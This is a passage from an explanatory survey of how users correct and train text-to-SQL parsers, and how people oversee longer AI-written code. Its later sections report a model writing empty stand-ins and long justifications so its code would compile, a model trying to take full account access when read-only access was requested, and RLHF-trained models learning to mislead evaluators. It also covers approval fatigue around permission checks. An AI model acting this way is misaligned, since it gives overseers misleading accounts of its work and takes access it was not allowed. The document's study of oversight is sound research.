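| Seq2Struct | 41.1% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| EditSQL | 28.0% | 57.6% | 66.6% |
| TaBERT | 22.7% | 65.2% | 71.1% |
| RAT-SQL | 21.3% | 69.7% | 74.0% |

NL-EDIT fixed a smaller share of the errors made by better parsers. Those errors tended to be in complex queries with long explanations, and the researchers suspect the model had trouble finding the place to edit. The last column assumes that users correct every wrong query they can get an explanation for and leave every right one alone. These parsers and correction models are far weaker than current language models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

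### Correcting one step at a time

If the hard part is finding the error, the user can point to it. *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (Mo, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that splits a SPARQL query into simple questions and shows each one with its answer. The user can replace, delete or insert a question.

In one example, a user wants to know the official language of the country that contains Al Sharqia Governorate. The system's first step correctly looks up the country, but its second looks up that country's capital. The user chooses to replace the second step and types "What is the official language of the above-named nation?" The system translates this into SPARQL and replaces the faulty step with it. Because the user has rephrased one small part of the request, the system doesn't have to work out where the change belongs.

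To train and test the system, Mo and colleagues built INSPIRED, a set of 10,374 dialogues about facts in Freebase, a large public knowledge base. Corrections raised the share of queries that matched the reference from 52.3% to 73.5%. Using the parser's second choice instead would have raised it only to 55.8%.

However, software compared each query with the reference, decided which steps to change, and wrote the new questions in clumsy template English. The 14 crowd workers behind the dialogues only made those questions sound natural. The system also received the correct names of the people and places in each question. The 73.5% therefore measures how well the model applied accurate corrections, not how well people could supply them. Mo and colleagues were still planning a study with real users.

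With a stronger parser and a simulated user that always knew which steps were wrong, the share of matching queries rose from 60.9% to 75.1% after one attempt at correction. It rose to 78.7% when the correction was reworded, and only to 79.0% when it was reworded again.

### Complaints that fit several repairs

Users often see a symptom without knowing its cause. In the three-student example, the wrong pets query returns "Alice, Ben". A user who knows that neither Alice owns both a cat and a dog might type "Alice shouldn't be on the list". Several repairs would satisfy this complaint:

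| Repair | Result now | When it would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out everyone called Alice | Ben | An Alice owns both a cat and a dog |
| Compare full names instead of first names | Ben | Two students have the same full name |
| Compare student numbers | Ben | Never, for this reason |

All three repairs take Alice off the list, so the user can't tell from the new result which one the system made. A faithful restatement of the query could show this, as could a small example database with another Alice in it. The system could also ask the user why Alice doesn't belong on the list. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) introduced STEPS, in which users avoid some of this ambiguity by editing the explanation directly.

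Yan, Srivastava and colleagues found in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2023) that some corrections in SPLASH were inaccurate or incomplete. The researchers left out cases that required adding or removing a whole subquery, because people's corrections for those were "very noisy".

They mainly wanted to generate artificial corrections for training. When they added about 2,400 corrections that resembled the ones people write, their model fixed 29.2% of EditSQL's errors, up from 25.7%. Adding the same number of template corrections, such as "find X in place of Y", didn't increase the share of queries fixed and made the model more likely to add errors. A system that does well with a simulated user's tidy corrections may therefore do worse with real people's.

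### Corrections that introduce new errors

A system can make the requested correction and still damage the rest of the query. One question in SPLASH is which city and country Alton airport is in. The parser's query had two conditions, that the airport's name is Alton and that the country is the USA. The worker asked the system to remove the country condition, but NL-EDIT removed both, so the new query would return the city and country of every airport.

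In another case, the query was supposed to list left-handed players in order of birth date but left out the condition on handedness. The worker wrote "make sure that player are left handed", but NL-EDIT added a condition on the date of birth instead, so the query now had two mistakes.

The published figures show how often corrections helped or did harm:

| Model | Fully fixed | Fewer errors, still wrong | Same number of errors | More errors |
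|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditSQL with corrections, 2020 | 25% | 22% | 29% | 24% |
| NL-EDIT, 2021 | 41% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| Yan and colleagues' model, 2023 | 33% | 41% | 14% | 11% |

The 2023 model faced a stricter test that counted wrong values as errors, so its lower share of full repairs doesn't mean it was worse than NL-EDIT. NL-EDIT did less damage than the 2020 model, which wrote out a whole new query, though NL-EDIT's extra training data may account for some of the difference. Editing a query can still damage it. In 29% of the cases where NL-EDIT failed to fix a query with a single error, it found the right edit but spoiled the result with unnecessary ones.

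With NL-EDIT, 59% of queries were still wrong after a correction, so users would have to check the new query as carefully as the first. They may be less inclined to, because the problem they complained about may be gone. A list of edits could help. If the system reported that it had removed the condition "airport name is Alton", the user would probably object at once.

Language models can cause the same kind of damage. KAIST, the South Korean university that developed the repair tool SafeQL, warns that a model asked to regenerate a whole query may alter parts that were already right. *ACTS-SQL* (2026) describes a system that instructs its model to edit the original query as little as possible. This instruction protects the query less well than NL-EDIT's method, because the model still writes the whole query and could change any part of it. Users of MISP had also complained about unwanted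 changes.

### Correcting a language model's SQL in conversation

Much of the recent work on "feedback" doesn't involve users. The examples of feedback-guided correction in the survey *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) use feedback from running the query. SafeQL likewise relies on error messages from the database, and a query that runs but returns the wrong answer doesn't produce one.

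Tests of longer conversations often use a simulated user, as Huo and colleagues did. In *Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (2025), the language model Qwen2.5-72B plays the user. *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL* describes a system that stores users' follow-up corrections and uses them when answering later questions, which improved accuracy on those questions by up to 14.9%. The figure does not measure how often a correction fixed the query it was about.

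Sullivan and colleagues observed real users, all of whom knew some SQL. One participant told ChatGPT the goal of a query, said the query still counted bonus points in months when the customer hadn't reached 700 units, and asked for a fix. This correction is in ordinary words because it describes the error in terms of customers and points and leaves the SQL to the model.

Of 136 prompts, 41% asked only for help understanding the query or the task, and 33% asked for a limited step, such as checking the participant's own idea. Only 26% asked the model to take over part of the work, such as finding or fixing the error. Participants used some of the model's code in 29 of the 43 tasks where they had access to it. In eight tasks, they judged the model's proposed repair before attempting their own.

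GPT-5.4 could usually repair the study's four queries from the task description, without being told what was wrong. So when the question is clear and the model is good enough, a correction may add little beyond the fact that the query is wrong. Corrections matter more when the question is ambiguous, for example when it doesn't specify whether to count pending orders.

Four queries are also too few to show that models can repair SQL in general. *Beyond Text-to-SQL* tested nearly 30 models on repairing the long scripts that companies use to move and reorganise data. The best, Claude-4-Sonnet, scored 36% on syntax errors and 32% on semantic errors. Newer models have since replaced it, but the scores show that such scripts can be much harder to repair than a query for a single answer.

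The 12 participants in the *PleaSQLarify* study knew some SQL, as did the people observed by Ipeirotis and Zheng. Ipeirotis and Zheng leave open whether users without SQL training would repair queries in the same way. The workers who wrote the SPLASH corrections had no SQL training, but they wrote one message per query and never saw what a system did with it.

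## Training a parser on its users' feedback

A correction usually helps only the user who makes it. But if a system trains on its users' judgements, later users may never see the same error.

### What a yes or no reveals

A user's yes or no is bandit feedback, meaning that it applies only to the output they saw. The term comes from slot machines, known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

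Suppose a parser gives three candidate queries probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and shows the user the first. If the user correctly approves it, the question and query form a complete training example, as useful as one from an expert. If the user rejects it, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the right query may be neither of them. A rejection only rules out one query, and the methods below differ mainly in how they make up for this.

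### Sending rejected queries to an expert

Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback*, paid someone to write the missing queries. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Fill in 22 templates with names from the schema to get simple questions with matching SQL, add paraphrases, and train a first parser on them.
2. Put the parser online. For each question, it writes a query, runs it and shows the user the result.
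3. If the user approves, add the question and query to the training data.
4. If the user rejects the result, have a crowd worker who knows SQL write the right query, and add that instead.
5. Retrain the parser and return to step 2.

They tried this on a database of academic papers in three stages. Each stage had ten new users, all computer science graduate students, who asked at least ten questions each. Besides the result, users saw whether the system had taken a name for an author, a venue or something else, and sometimes another question that produces the same SQL. Users could mark a result as incomplete if the query seemed right but the database lacked some of the data, and this counted as approval.

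| Stage | Training data | Queries that users approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,746 examples from templates and paraphrases | 25.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus questions from stage 1 | 53.7% |
| 3 | The same, plus questions from stage 2 | 63.5% |

The questions were about equally complex in all three stages, so the parser probably improved. But users rejected three quarters of the queries in the first stage, so most of the new training examples came from the crowd worker. Users mainly contributed by picking out the queries that needed an expert's attention.

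Iyer and colleagues checked the users' judgements from the last stage. Users had rejected 6.1% of the correct queries, mostly because incomplete data made a total look wrong. These rejections wasted some of the crowd worker's time. Users had also approved 6.3% of the incorrect queries, which is more serious because those queries became training examples.

The 6.3% figure overstates how well users caught silent errors, meaning wrong queries that still ran. In that stage, 22.3% of all queries didn't run at all, and those are easy to reject. If users rejected all of these, the published rates imply that they approved about 18% of the wrong queries that did run, though this estimate rests on only a few approvals. The users were also judging results from their own field, while most people who query a database for unknown facts don't know enough to judge the results.

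A simulation suggests that retraining the parser more often reduces how much work experts must do. It used a set of geography questions and a simulated user who never misjudged a result. The expert had to write 70% of the queries when the parser was retrained after every 150 questions, but 54% when it was retrained after every 50.

### Learning from a log of old judgements

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, trained a parser without having an expert write replacements for rejected queries. It answers questions about OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map database. Few people know the database's query language, and ordinary users can't check an answer such as 951 hotels in Paris.

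The training data is a log with three items for each question:

- x<sub>t</sub>, the question
- y<sub>t</sub>, the query that the old parser produced
- δ<sub>t</sub>, the user's feedback, here 1 for approval and 0 for rejection

Learning from such a log is called counterfactual because it asks how well a new parser would have done, given only feedback on the old parser's choices. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, had developed the approach for machine translation. Written as a reward to maximise, the basic objective is

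R = (1/n) ∑ δ<sub>t</sub> · π(y<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>)

Here n is the number of logged questions, and π(y<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the new parser assigns to the logged query. The method is called deterministic propensity matching (DPM). "Deterministic" means that the old parser always showed its most probable query. If it had sometimes shown other queries at random, training could have corrected for its bias toward certain queries by dividing each term by the probability of showing that query. Companies tend to avoid this kind of randomization because some users would get worse answers.

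Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that a system can maximise this objective by giving every logged output a probability of 1, including those with low rewards. One remedy is to divide by the total probability of the logged queries:

R<sub>reweighted</sub> = ∑ δ<sub>t</sub> · π(y<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>) / ∑ π(y<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>)

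Take a log with two questions, where the user approved one query and rejected the other:

| New probability of the approved query | New probability of the rejected query | Basic objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The basic objective gives the same score to a parser that repeats the rejected query and one that drops it, while the reweighted objective scores the second one higher. But the reweighted objective also gives a perfect score to the parser in the last row, which assigns almost no probability to the approved query. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler suggest stopping training as soon as results on a separate set of questions get worse.

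Neither formula determines what should replace a rejected query, so the probability taken from it could go to an even worse one. A second model can help by predicting the reward for outputs that nobody has judged. In a simulated test on translating German talks into English, reweighting alone raised BLEU, a standard translation score, by 0.67 points, while a method that added such a model raised it by 2.02.

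Lawrence and Riezler trained the semantic parser with reweighting but no reward model. They had to modify the reweighting because the parser, a neural network, trained on batches of 80 questions, and recalculating the denominator over the whole log for each batch would have taken too long. Instead, they calculated the denominator with a slightly older version of the parser and updated it about four times per pass through the data. They argue that this "one-step-late" version keeps the benefits of reweighting, but concede that it loses the formal justification. With feedback of 0 or 1, it also no longer directly lowers the probability of rejected queries, because they add nothing to the numerator and the denominator stays fixed while the parser learns from a batch.

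### Marking parts of a query right or wrong

Lawrence and Riezler got more out of each rejection by asking users which part of the query was wrong. A program turns the query into a form with up to eight types of statement, such as the town, the kind of place and the distance. Users mark each statement "Yes" or "No", and can hover over a database term to see a description of it. If the parser mistook hotels for restaurants in the question "How many hotels are there in Paris?", the form would contain roughly this:

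| Statement | Value in the query | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Town | Paris | Yes |
| Place to find | amenity: restaurant | No |
| Type of question | How many | Yes |

Lawrence and Riezler (2018) point out in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* that without the form, the user would see only a number and would not know that the parser had counted restaurants.

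The program then passes each answer back to the tokens in the query that produced the statement. The token-level objective is

R<sub>token</sub> = (1/n) ∑<sub>t</sub> ∑<sub>j</sub> δ<sub>t,j</sub> · log π(y<sub>t,j</sub> | earlier tokens, x<sub>t</sub>)

where y<sub>t,j</sub> is token j of query t, and δ<sub>t,j</sub> is 1 if the user marked its statement as right and 0 if not. In the hotel example, training reinforces "Paris" and "how many" and ignores the wrong tag. The parser still has to learn the tag for hotels from other questions.

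Nine people filled in forms for 995 queries, with one person judging each query, as would usually happen in a live system. Each form took 16.4 seconds on average, and 728 took less than 10. The nine marked every statement as right for 531 queries.

The original parser, trained on 2,000 pairs of questions and correct queries that came mostly from software, had an F1 score of 57.45. This score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that were correct. Further training changed it as follows:

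| Method | Gain from human feedback, 995 queries | Gain from simulated feedback, 22,765 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on fully approved queries | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| DPM | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| DPM, reweighted | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token-level | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token-level, reweighted | +0.99 | +6.96 |

With human feedback, the best method gained about one point and did significantly better than both the original parser and training on the approved queries alone. The gain was small, but the feedback took people only about four and a half hours in total.

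In the simulation, software compared each query with the known correct query, so the feedback contained no mistakes. Lawrence and Riezler report a gain of 7.45 points in their text but 6.96 in their results table. The simulated log was also 23 times as long as the human one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more feedback from that of perfect feedback. More than four fifths of the simulated gain came from simply training on the fully approved queries.

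Nearly all the improvement was in vocabulary. Of the test questions that the parser got right only after training on human feedback, 90% had earlier produced a query with a wrong tag, such as "retail" for a florist, and only 4% a query with a wrong structure. The form suits tag errors because it lists the parts of a query separately. It would be less useful for the wrong pets query, where each part is right on its own.

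### Asking about uncertain steps and trusting the rest

In *An Imitation Game for Learning Semantic Parsers from User Interaction*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained a parser on users' answers to MISP's questions. Their method, NEIL, is a form of imitation learning in which the parser learns to copy the user's choices in situations that the parser reaches by its own actions.

Suppose the parser is writing a query about the basketball player Jalen Rose and is about to look for his name in the column of schools and clubs. If it is unsure, it asks, and the user picks the column of players instead. NEIL records every step of the query, with a weight that determines whether it counts in training:

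| Situation | Choice recorded | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The parser's probability is at least 0.95 | Its own | 1 |
| The probability is lower and the user settles the choice | The user's | 1 |
| The probability is lower and the user rejects every option | The next available option | 0 |

After every 1,000 questions, the parser retrains on everything recorded so far. Yao and colleagues considered giving unresolved steps a negative weight, to push the parser away from them, but found that this disrupted training.

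Treating confident choices as correct provides far more training data than the users' answers alone, but it also means that the parser learns from its own confident mistakes. Yao and colleagues derive a limit on the harm. If a query has T steps, the expected number of errors is at most

T × (ε + 2Tℓe) + a constant

Here ε is the lowest average error the parser could have reached on its training steps, ℓ is the largest possible loss on one step, and e is the average probability that the parser is confident but wrong. For a parser trained entirely on expert labels, the corresponding term is Tε, so the extra loss from trusting confident choices depends mainly on e.

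The additional term also grows with the square of the query's length. With ℓ = 1 and e = 0.01, it is 0.5 errors for a 5-step query and 8 for a 20-step query. This is a worst case, but it suggests that confident mistakes do more harm in longer queries.

The analysis assumes that users' answers are always right, each question has only one correct sequence of steps, and each round of training has unlimited data. It also assumes a convex loss function, which has no separate dips where training can get stuck. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition, so they rely on experiments for evidence about real parsers.

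All the users in those experiments were simulated. On WikiSQL, a parser that began with 10% of the expert-labelled data and learned the rest through NEIL matched the reference query for 77.6% of test questions, compared with 79.4% for the same parser trained entirely on expert labels. NEIL needed less than a tenth as many annotations, counting each step of an expert's query as one. It did much worse when the parser began with only 1% of the data, and it also fell well short of expert training on Spider's more complex queries. The parsers tended to be overconfident, and more training didn't fix this.

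Yao and colleagues also tested a system that learned only from yes-or-no judgements of results. It did worse than NEIL, although the simulated user never misjudged a result. Some wrong queries happened to return the right result, and the system added them to its training data.

### When users approve silent errors

In an invented example of how such approvals can affect training, 20 users ask the pets database for students who own two kinds of pet. The parser wrongly matches students by first name in 12 of the queries and correctly matches them by student number in the other 8. No two students currently share a first name, so every result is correct and the users approve all 20 queries.

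The parser now trains on 12 wrong examples and 8 right ones. If it can't predict the right form from the question, it will learn to give the wrong form a probability of about 60%. Since it always writes its most probable query, it will then make the mistake every time instead of 60% of the time. Nobody will reject these queries, so no expert will see them.

Catching even a few of the errors can reverse this, especially if an expert replaces the rejected queries:

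| Wrong queries caught, out of 12 | Training examples if the system discards rejected queries | Training examples if an expert corrects them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 wrong, 8 right | 12 wrong, 8 right |
| 3 | 9 wrong, 8 right | 9 wrong, 11 right |
| 6 | 6 wrong, 8 right | 6 wrong, 14 right |

Expert labels also contain errors. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) cites audits that found errors in up to 52% of the items in widely used datasets. Automatic judgements can fail in the same way as the users in the example. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that Spider's databases are so simple that wrong queries can return the expected result, which makes the training signal unreliable.

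A system could ask several users to judge each query, as Berant and colleagues did when they kept only queries that at least two of three workers had marked as correct. How much this helps depends on why people miss errors. Suppose a parser gets 900 of 1,000 queries right, and each user approves 94% of the right queries and 37% of the wrong ones. The 37% could arise because all 100 errors are equally hard to spot and users make their mistakes independently. It could also arise because no user can spot 30 of the errors and each user approves 10% of the other 70.

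| Rule for adding a query to the training data | Right queries added | Wrong queries added, errors equally hard | Wrong queries added, 30 invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user approves | 846 | 37 | 37 |
| At least two of three approve | 891 | 31 | 32 |
| All three approve | 748 | 5 | 30 |

Requiring all three approvals removes most of the wrong examples in the first case but hardly any in the second, where users cannot see the error. Showing users different evidence, such as a small database with two students called Alice, would help more in the second case.

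Another option is to weight each approval by how reliable users are, as APEL's model of annotator error does. With the rates above, an approval multiplies the odds that a query is right by 0.94/0.37, or about 2.5. This raises a prior probability of 90% to 96% and one of 50% to 72%, so the second query should count for less in training. But if users approve right and wrong name-matching queries equally often, their approval of such a query should not change the odds, and a single average error rate would hide this.

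Software checks may catch errors that users miss. *SQLens* combines many unreliable checks, some based on the database and others on a language model, into an estimated probability that each query is correct. It then trains an error detector on these estimates. A system could treat a user's approval as one more unreliable check.

### Storing feedback instead of retraining

Many systems from 2025 and 2026 leave the language model unchanged. They store users' feedback and add the relevant parts to the prompt when a similar question comes up. If a user mistakenly approves a wrong query, the system may still use it as an example for the next similar question, but a stored example is much easier to find and delete than something a network has learned.

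Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, tested this at the bank JPMorganChase with GPT-4o and BIRD questions. For half of the questions about each database, the system revised its query in response to comments until the query was right or the conversation grew too long. It stored the successful queries, along with general lessons and facts about the database. Accuracy on the other half rose from 32.4% to 51.3%. Storing only the questions and their final queries raised it to 49.4%, so the lessons and facts added only 1.9 points.

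In this experiment, another copy of GPT-4o that could see the correct SQL gave feedback in place of a human. It never approved a query whose result differed from that of the correct SQL, and its comments could draw on the solution. Cook and colleagues leave the effect of unreliable feedback to future research. They also warn that stored knowledge may become outdated when a database's schema changes.

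Some systems store past repairs for reuse. *Memo-SQL* (2026) looks for past errors that resemble the current query and shows the model how each was fixed. *MIRA* (2026) reuses confirmed corrections from the same database. Across two benchmarks and three parsers, MIRA repaired 261 queries and broke 18 that had been correct.

Other systems require approval before feedback affects later users. *FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for searching cancer trials that stores clinicians' approved edits to its SQL as examples. *GenEdit* (Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, 2025) presents a system with stricter checks that companies already use. When one user complained that a query covered all sports organisations, writing "I only care about our organizations", GenEdit proposed three changes to its stored examples and instructions. Users can try such changes on the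 original question before submitting them. The system then tests whether the changes break other queries, and a person must approve them before they take effect. It also keeps a history so that the company can undo a change later.

These checks would probably stop an edit that breaks a query in the test set, but not one that causes silent errors on questions of a kind the tests don't cover. Maamari and colleagues track how many proposed edits experts accept, but don't report that number or how much the feedback improved accuracy.

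## From database queries to longer machine-written programs

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI outputs that are hard for people to verify, such as a summary of a book the supervisor hasn't read. Zhong and colleagues place APEL in this line of research because people can use it to judge programs they don't understand. They hope such methods will make it easier to supervise AI systems that act by writing and running code. But they write that they are "not close to enabling expert-level labeling for arbitrary programming languages".

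Longer programs raise many of the same problems as database queries. The person responsible for a program often can't read it, and a silent error can still produce a believable result. Questions about how the program should behave can still replace some of the reading. For example, someone who knows no Python can say whether a booking system should put two guests in the same room.

Longer programs also differ from queries in four ways. Many take irreversible actions, and they contain far more code than a user could check step by step. The system that wrote the code often explains it too, and developers train such systems partly on human approval.

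### Judging tests instead of code

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, apply an idea close to APEL's to Python. In their system, TiCoder, a language model writes several versions of a function and some tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every version. If p versions pass a test and f versions fail it, the test's score is

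min(p, f) / max(p, f)

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score. A test that half of the versions pass scores 1, and it lets the system discard half of them whatever the user answers. A test that every version passes scores 0.

One function should accept only text made of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. The user can say no without reading any code, and TiCoder then removes the versions of the function that accept it.

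An earlier paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), evaluated TiCoder in simulation and left a user study for later. In the 2024 study, 15 programmers each did three tasks, looking each time for the one correct function among five. The other four contained real mistakes by GPT-3.5. Participants used a different assistant for each task. One showed all five functions. The other two first asked about two tests. With one of these, participants judged the proposed output, and with the other they supplied the output.

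| | No tests | Judge the output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Time per task | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), as were both reductions in workload. The 64% and the differences in time could be due to chance.

People made more mistakes when they had to work out the output themselves than when they judged a proposed one. In one task, the function finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so it should return 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. In another task, though, both proposed outputs were wrong and everyone rejected them.

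A wrong answer does more harm in TiCoder than in APEL, because TiCoder discards every version that conflicts with the answer, including all the correct ones. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a test.

The study doesn't show that people who can't program could choose the right function without reading code. After two correct answers, three or four functions remained, so a random pick would have been right 25–33% of the time. Most of the 84% success rate therefore depended on the participants' ability to examine and run code. The researchers had also chosen tests that were sure to catch at least one faulty version. They doubt that the method would work for complex software whose tests users can't judge.

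### Actions that nobody can undo

A query that only reads data doesn't change the database, so a user who notices a mistake can ask again. But a program that deletes files may do damage before anyone sees a result, so users have to check it before it runs.

Coding agents, which write code and run commands on a user's computer, usually handle this by asking permission. Anthropic's agent asks by default before it changes a file or runs a command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

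Most commands are probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that people are careless. To find out how often people catch a dangerous one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

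If people approve about 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 1.12, compared with 1.7 for DidYouMean's annotators. After 50 requests, the multiplier for commands would be about 1.02, so an approval would provide almost no information. These figures are rough because the 97% comes from ordinary users and the 86% from the testers.

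Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, a program that reviews each command and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so human approval would have added very little to the automatic check.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default on several plans in August 2026, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the study. The study doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier or the testers blocked, which makes the detection rates hard to interpret. The testers might also have been more careful at work, because in the study's test environment they had no projects of their own to lose.

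Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than individual commands. But a plan, like a restatement, also describes the work at a level where users can compare it with what they wanted. A few questions at that level may be more useful than hundreds about single commands.

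### More code than anyone can read

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case of supervising machine-written code. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time as they translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The original code was 535,496 lines long, and the translation took 11 days. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so the translation seems to be in everyday use.

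The change added just over a million lines. To read them all in 11 days, one person would have to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping. Sumner read many of them beside the original, but he relied mainly on automated tests and reviews by Claude. Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million individual checks, could test both versions. Two more copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code and looked for reasons it was wrong.

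The new version passed the entire suite but still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust left the whole line out of the finished product, including a step the program needed, though the version for developers worked normally. A reader comparing the two lines could easily have approved the translation. Sumner reports that all 19 regressions have been fixed.

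This is good evidence that one expert can supervise far more code than he can read, at least in favourable conditions. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude. A translation has an unusually clear goal, because the new program should do what the old one did. Someone who asks for a new program has no old version to compare it with, usually has no test suite, and may have made an ambiguous request.

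Catching every error is harder in a longer program. If a program has n errors and a checker catches each one independently with probability d, the chance of catching them all is dⁿ. Even a checker who caught 99% of errors, as Elgohary and colleagues' workers did, would have only a 37% chance of catching all the errors in a program with 100.

Choosing between candidates is also harder. APEL needs at least one correct candidate, and a long program is much less likely than a query to be entirely correct. A system could ask about one function at a time, as TiCoder does, but it would miss errors in how the functions work together.

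### Explanations from the system that wrote the code

Templates can restate a query, but summarising half a million lines of code takes a language model, often the same one that wrote the code. Its summary may describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does.

Sumner ran into a version of this problem when he asked Claude to get the code to compile, that is, into a form the computer can run. Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours.

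An accurate explanation can leave out the important part. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The explanation "Give this user access to billing" would have been accurate for either role.

One protection is to keep the author's reasoning from the reviewer. Sumner's reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasons for it, so a persuasive justification couldn't influence them. One reviewer found that code that compiled and looked plausible would release the same memory twice, which can cause a crash. But the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

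### Systems trained to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If people sometimes approve wrong outputs, training may reward whatever made those outputs convincing. Errors could then become more common and harder to detect.

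Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a small model that wrote solutions to programming problems. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they substituted the two easiest tests for human approval and rewarded the model in training for programs that passed them. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. The students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

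| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that people approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Share of all judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The model got hardly any better at solving the problems. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

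In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the paper's code and cast doubt on how far its results apply to ordinary training. The worst problems affected a separate experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the model could learn to sound convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave the models the full stories and made other changes, including switching to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

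They didn't repeat the programming experiment or any of the tests with people. In the programming experiment's code, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long. A limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They still consider the general risk plausible, but think the paper probably exaggerates its size.

Another, narrower explanation for the programming result is that a model rewarded for passing simple tests got better at passing simple tests, including the ones people wrote. In methods such as TiCoder, a test is therefore weaker evidence if the model has trained to pass tests like it. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct rather than just to pass a weak check, and those models' wrong outputs misled people much less often. The models in both papers are far weaker than current ones, so the 47.9%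 doesn't indicate how often people approve wrong programs today.

### Can people oversee code they don't understand?

Sumner's account supports the view that tests and AI assistance can keep human checking workable. He decided what the program had to do, looked for patterns in the failures, and changed the instructions when something kept going wrong. Wen and colleagues list other forms of help, such as AI systems that criticise an answer or debate it with each other, but point out that researchers have rarely tested these on errors that are likely to mislead people.

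The opposing view is that approving something without understanding it isn't oversight. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that people approved 93% of requests, and argues that many of those approvals are not meaningful reviews. If so, asking for approval mainly makes people responsible for decisions they haven't really considered. A classifier may block more dangerous commands, but it doesn't help anyone better understand what the system is doing.

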